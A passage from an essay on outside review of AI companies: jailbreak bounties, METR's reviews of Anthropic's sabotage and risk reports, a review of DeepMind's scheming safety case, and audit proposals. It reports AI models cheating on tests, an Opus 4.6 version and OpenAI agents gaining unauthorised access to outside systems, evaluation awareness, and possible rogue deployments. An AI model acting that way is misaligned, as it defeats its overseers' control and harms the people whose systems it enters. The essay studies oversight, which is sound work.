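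Both authors have a stake in this, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper had a report ignored. But they quote the companies' own contract terms.

Some secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak for weapons questions shouldn't be on social media before the company has fixed it. A permanent ban on disclosure goes much further. If a bounty's participants can never speak, the public can't tell whether they found nothing or found ten universal jailbreaks. A researcher may also be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

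Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Anthropic likewise told HAWK's designers before it told the public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and coordinate fixes across companies. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at an American software institute, has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies don't have to cooperate.

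### What the British agencies asked

In September 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how far software's bounty and disclosure programmes would suit AI, in a joint post titled *From bugs to bypasses* on AISI's website. According to Professional Security, their advice drew partly on AISI's work evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

The agencies broadly welcomed the bounties started by OpenAI and Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice. A developer should define what counts as success and deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

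They left some of the hardest questions open, including how public a programme should be, what rewards it needs, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where people will use the model. Severity is harder to judge for an AI safeguard than for a cipher. Cryptographers can compare the work an attack takes with the work of trying every key, but a company has to decide how much a partly correct answer would help someone build a weapon. Companies have a reason to grade their own failures leniently, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

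A developer can publish useful evidence from a bounty without revealing any attacks. Anthropic's account of its 2025 challenge gave the number of participants, the hours they spent, the conditions, the successes and the payments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose adding regular figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. Attackers would gain little from these figures, but outsiders could at least see whether skilled people had been trying and how often they had succeeded.

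## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports, 2025 and 2026

A bounty can show whether skilled people get past one filter, but the overall danger of a company's models also depends on what they can do, how they tend to behave and how closely the company monitors them. Some developers publish a risk report, which estimates the risks from their models given the mitigations in place. Others write a safety case, which argues from evidence, in a structured way, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders have published several reviews of these documents since 2025.

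METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does much of this work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

### Reviewing somebody else's argument

In METR's reviews, the developer writes the argument. A few METR staff then read an unredacted version, question the developer, ask for more evidence and publish a critique. The developer usually revises the report during the review.

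METR distinguishes reviewing a developer's report from making its own assessment, in which METR decides which dangers to consider and gathers the evidence itself. Reviewing takes less work, but a reviewer who starts from the developer's list of dangers may miss whatever the developer missed. METR said after its first review that outsiders should do both. It also said its methods would not yet work against a developer trying to game them.

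### The pilot report, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the company's models, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. It considered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research or the data used to train its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

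They gave three general reasons: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes just under ten weeks of work, about twice as long as the Skipjack panel had. METR saw the full draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and some unpublished test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. METR wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

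One item on the checklist exposed a mistake that nobody could have caught from the published report alone. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought helps people notice bad intentions. It is less informative if training has rewarded or punished what the model writes there, because the model may learn to write what looks good. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

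METR agreed with the overall conclusion. Its main objection was that Anthropic had argued only about complex tasks. A model might keep quiet about a bad motive out of simple habit, without explicit reasoning, and the company's tests could miss this. METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could distort the results.

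To show that its audits worked, Anthropic had given a model a fault and asked auditors to find it, which they did. METR replied that the fault was broad and easy to trigger, so the trial gave little evidence about subtler or rarer ones. In terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic had shown that p was high for an obvious fault, but the worry was about faults for which p might be close to zero. METR still thought that Opus 4 was too limited to pose much danger.

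### METR's test for redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment in public on what it had removed from the report. METR used four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing.
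- **Materiality:** whether anything removed bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions in the pilot were small and covered details of how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how those models differed across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR found the redactions justified and confirmed that the public version marked every one.

METR considered only two of the redacted items important to its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. For the computing estimate, the public was relying on METR, which was relying on Anthropic because it could not directly verify the figure.

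The criteria also apply only to passages that a company writes and then removes, not to evidence that it never puts in the report.

### Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic's next report made much the same claim about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR had about three weeks to review the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that the reviewers received the full text and another internal critique, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

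The report had five redactions, and METR thought that disclosing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk. Its criticisms were minor. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but METR said that one of those contained none and was merely commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. However, Anthropic had told METR other things privately that were not in the report, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate.

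METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with two main objections. The first was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's tests of its behaviour. METR marked itself "uncertain" on this claim, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

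The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, with three months of improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes with a new model, showed that three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. If Anthropic asked only those five to reconsider, the follow-up could only have reduced the number who thought the model could replace a researcher.

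METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Six months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that in January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. METR's statement was still accurate, because this happened in a test and not in public use. But nobody knew about the incident in March, so the lack of known incidents was a little weaker as evidence than it had seemed.

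Anthropic had missed this case in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the relevant transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The outside review helped before the reviewers had read anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the evidence for them.

METR published separate reviews of the draft it first received and the revised draft, and recommended the first review to readers. The revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic may have improved the argument without making the model any safer, and readers of only the second review would not know how many problems METR had found in the original draft.

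METR dropped some other objections for reasons that the public cannot see. For example, it had asked for an analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained privately, and METR marked the issue as resolved. Anthropic also privately told METR about methodological problems in one experiment, which probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but more inclined to suspect undetected problems in other experiments.

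Later that month, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. The risk argument for Opus 4.6 depended partly on monitoring and security. The vulnerabilities suggest that reading an argument about a safeguard is a poor substitute for attacking the safeguard itself, though they don't necessarily make METR's verdict wrong.

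### The right answer for inadequate reasons, May 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR (2026) reviewed this section in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

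METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

METR thus answered two separate questions, whether the risk was low and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. The Skipjack panel had treated the equivalent questions as one when it inferred "no significant risk" from an NSA process that looked thorough. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the second answer, which is arguably more useful because the company could use the same weak method on a more dangerous model.

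METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's much more capable successor to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview already existed by the time the reviewers finished.

### The August report and its two reviews

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assessed models up to July 15. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the changes in the report. The company raised its risk rating for misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

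METR reviewed the two sections separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

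For the section on automated research, METR had much more information because it was also studying the pace of research inside Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

A doubling in speed matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

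METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This disagreement was more serious than the earlier ones, in which METR objected to how Anthropic argued for its conclusions. This time, METR used data that Anthropic had supplied to dispute a factual claim that helped determine when the company's precautions would apply.

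### Measuring the speed-up from inside

METR published its own findings the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Unlike METR's reviews, this was an independent case, though it depended on the company's records. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw over about eleven weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

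METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of two, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

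Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that figure. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no strong evidence of anything that would stop further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as more data came in.

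The assessment also supports METR's complaint about surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Personal productivity differs from company-wide progress, and METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Still, the sixfold gap between employees' estimates of their own speedup and the company's overall speedup is a good reason not to base a risk assessment on a staff survey.

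### What the public got to read

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, which they did. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

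The redactions hardly affected the argument in the pilot, but in November they covered the core of it. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence and that the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to do the same and so increase the risk that worried METR.

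This argument for secrecy is better than most, because telling people how to accelerate AI research is more like publishing a working attack than publishing a cipher. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, as McCandlish himself said, and an outsider can't tell which passages the company would have removed for safety alone.

Trusting METR is also harder because the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. METR deserves credit for making this public, but readers can't take a side without seeing the evidence.

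Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, compared the public version with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Her conclusion was firmer than METR's, which called this "plausible" for the July models, but she also considered later data. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anyone with the two documents can follow her argument, but it depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate.

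### A review from the outside: DeepMind's safety case

By contrast, a team led by people from the research programme Arcadia Impact had little contact with Google DeepMind when reviewing one of its safety cases, and worked mostly from published material. The safety case assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developers' intentions.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) say that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

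The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It divides a case into claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", or specific reasons to doubt a step, and the case succeeds only if no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. All six reviewers first read the case alone and noted their concerns. Two of them later each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion, so it did not depend entirely on the developer's framing.

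Google DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If the first two statements are true, the third follows. The reviewers' most interesting objection was to the first. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Google DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that amounted to an intuitive analogy.

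They offered two counterexamples in which the damage required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

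One weakness of the Knight Capital example is that the loss didn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, or deaths or injuries on a large scale. Both cases were also accidents, so a defender of Google DeepMind's argument could reply that they don't show that someone could plan the same thing undetected. But Google DeepMind's premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike case alone casts doubt on that.

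The reviewers had to write their own definition of severe harm because the safety case contained none. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know which tools and safeguards came with the model. They had no hazard analysis from the company to compare with their own, and did not know whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

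METR could have asked Google DeepMind about most of these things, and good answers might have resolved some of the objections. But if Google DeepMind had answered in confidence, the public would have had to take the reviewers' word for those answers. As it is, anyone can compare the safety case with the review and decide who has the better argument.

### Four companies at once

In February 2026, while reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR began piloting a third approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR itself chose the question of whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

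Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR added its own tests and organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

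Such an assessment can reveal things that a review of one model's risk report may miss, such as a weakness several companies share. Assessors also don't have to wait for a company to write or release anything. METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies could not veto the industry-wide report, but each could hide or anonymise its own confidential information. Each could also withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of that information, so readers can't be sure that only four companies started. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the findings less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest controls.

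METR said that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. A reader commented under the report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies do.

### Whom the reader ends up trusting

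How far a review moves trust from the developer to the reviewer varies from one statement to the next. These examples come from METR's work on Anthropic:

| Statement | Who was in a position to check it |
|---|---|
| Five of 16 employees changed their survey answers after a follow-up | Anyone, in Anthropic's system card |
| Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 of METR's test runs | METR, which had the records |
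| The March redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions | METR |
| About 80% of the speed-up came from AI | METR and Anthropic, since most of the reasoning is redacted |
| Opus 4 used a certain amount more effective computing power than its predecessor | Anthropic |

The reader has to trust both organisations on the last of these. METR might misjudge what it was told, and Anthropic might have given it wrong information, as it mistakenly did about the chain of thought.

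Trusting METR still seems better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has less to gain from a low risk rating and has access that the public lacks. Its record is harder to assess. METR accepted that the risk was low in all five reviews, which it would probably have done if the risk was low, but also if it was reluctant to contradict a company whose cooperation it needed. The lack of a catastrophe since then doesn't show which explanation is right, because even an unacceptably high risk would usually not have led to one.

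Published disagreement helps readers tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. Suppose a reader thinks that a report's conclusion is as likely to be wrong as right, and that its reviewer is equally likely to be careful or to approve everything. Suppose also that a careful reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a wrong conclusion and would never reject a correct one. An endorsement then lowers the chance that the conclusion is wrong from 50% to 41%. If the reader checks the reviewer's published objections, finds them sound and becomes 90% sure that the reviewer is careful, the same endorsement lowers the chance to 32%.

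METR's agreement should add confidence only about the kinds of mistakes METR has shown it can find, such as a miscounted survey or a gap in an argument. Neither METR nor Anthropic yet has a reliable way to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Both may miss a flaw that appears only then, so METR's agreement adds little confidence that no such flaw exists.

Published objections also let outsiders reach a different verdict. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found several claims in the August report hard to evaluate from outside, but still objected that Anthropic had been slow to notice its models' unintended internet access and asked whether it would notice something worse. METR's May review gives readers even more material for reaching their own verdict. A reader who thinks a lack of public reports is poor evidence can accept METR's criticism of the survey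 and reject METR's conclusion that the risk was very low.

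## Who reviews AI companies, and who can stop or edit them

METR could publish its objections because Anthropic allowed it to. Anthropic invited METR in, decided what it could see and, in November, removed much of METR's evidence before the public could read it. These arrangements limit what METR's reviews can reveal, however careful its staff are.

A reviewer's independence depends on who chose the reviewer, who pays, who controls access, who can cut the text, and whether an unfavourable verdict has consequences. Few reviewers are independent by all of these measures. The Committee of Visitors freely criticised NIST for relying on the NSA in the Dual EC case, but the NSA was still deciding which of its messages to release.

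The best evidence on choice and payment comes from pollution audits in India.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for it and left the other 240 under the old rules. At the 233 plants, they changed several things:

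- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had technicians take readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

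Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

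By these figures, a clean report was weak evidence of compliance under the old system. If every plant the auditors reported really was over the limit, they caught 7 of every 59 violators, which makes p about 12%. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and 52 of those were over the limit. A pass therefore lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%. If the auditors had passed 80% fewer violators, about 10 would have passed along with the 41 clean plants, and a pass would have lowered the chance to about 20%.

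We can't tell from the Gujarat experiment which change mattered most, because the researchers made the changes together. The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI companies than to factories. A technician can repeat a measurement of soot, but no instrument measures the risk from an AI model. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, while only a handful of organisations can review the most advanced AI models. An unpaid reviewer such as METR has no fee to lose, but it can lose its access, which could have a similar effect.

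### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for AI that resembles financial auditing. Auditors would see a company's confidential records, test its claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. The paper argues that companies can't establish trust through publication alone, because they have good reasons to keep some details secret and most readers couldn't interpret those details.

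The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They would also choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor took for granted. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

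A level roughly indicates the value of p in the earlier calculation. An auditor at level 1 might have a good chance of noticing a bad argument but almost none of noticing a false figure in the company's records. METR was in that position when it had to take Anthropic's word for the computing power behind Opus 4. A label stating this limit would help readers who know only that an outside expert agreed.

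Under the proposal, an audit report would also state the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them stopped being true. METR's May review, which Mythos Preview had already made outdated, is an example of why this is needed.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

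One objection is that the public would still see only conclusions and perhaps a redacted report, while company boards and sometimes regulators would get the full version. The public would have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and somebody would have to check the auditor. To address this, the proposal calls for accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite clean reports from its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

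A more basic objection is that AI auditors have no equivalent of accounting rules. An auditor could follow every step correctly and still miss behaviour that appears only when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. The paper warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that the number of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality, though these aims conflict at least for a while. If governments required audits before there were enough competent auditors, companies would collect certificates that made people more confident without making the models safer.

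The people proposing the system also have some stake in it. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of companies that sell insurance or safety certification. But they know the practical problems better than most critics do, and the argument doesn't depend on their reputations.

### What the companies promised on paper

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit the most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much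 of the shortfall was not due to technical limits.

Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by staff who don't report to the people they check. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies used phrases like "may consider" for important actions and often left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

The promises of outside review had similar gaps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provided for third-party tests only if the company thought a model needed deeper testing and such tests were available and feasible. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures, so a company could pass such a review with procedures that did nothing to reduce the danger.

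The scores measure companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice. For example, Anthropic gave METR more chances to criticise it than its written policy required. But written commitments still matter because outsiders can hold a company to them, whereas a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever a reviewer becomes inconvenient.

### Six outsiders inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would embed them too.

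Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions.

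Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

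Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for secrecy. Some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company withholds model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. METR keeps the six evaluators apart from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the evaluators see.

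These are reasonable precautions, but a narrow category can still include the most important evidence, as it did in METR's November study. A reader would need details of how to train better models to judge whether Anthropic's research was accelerating, but those details are commercially sensitive.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top and the others on weaker terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Careless publication on that subject could do harm, so some control is sensible, but a right to approve the whole review gives Anthropic much more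 control than a right to remove dangerous details. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The largest difference is that examiners work for a regulator, which can order a bank to change its behaviour. The bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit. METR can tell the public what it found, but the company decides whether to act on it.

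### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to records helps reviewers only if they know what to ask for, and employees are often the people who can tell them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October therefore alarmed people who worked with outside evaluators.

The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate. They spent only six days on site, over three visits, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Their main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak.

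Korbak was one of the three people dismissed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account. He said OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

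Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

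OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter that advanced models must stay monitorable.

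In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers said in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Both sides therefore seem to accept that contact with outsiders played some part, but they disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

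Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company had a legitimate interest in controlling what employees shared outside it, since an employee who could send anything to a reviewer could also send trade secrets. But the researchers could hardly answer an accusation that the company wouldn't specify. OpenAI could have let someone both sides trusted read the evidence in confidence and say whether it supported the dismissals.

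Whichever side is right, the effect on later reviews could be much the same. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but doesn't know what he did wrong, has a reason to say less to the next evaluator, who is then less likely to hear about a problem.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

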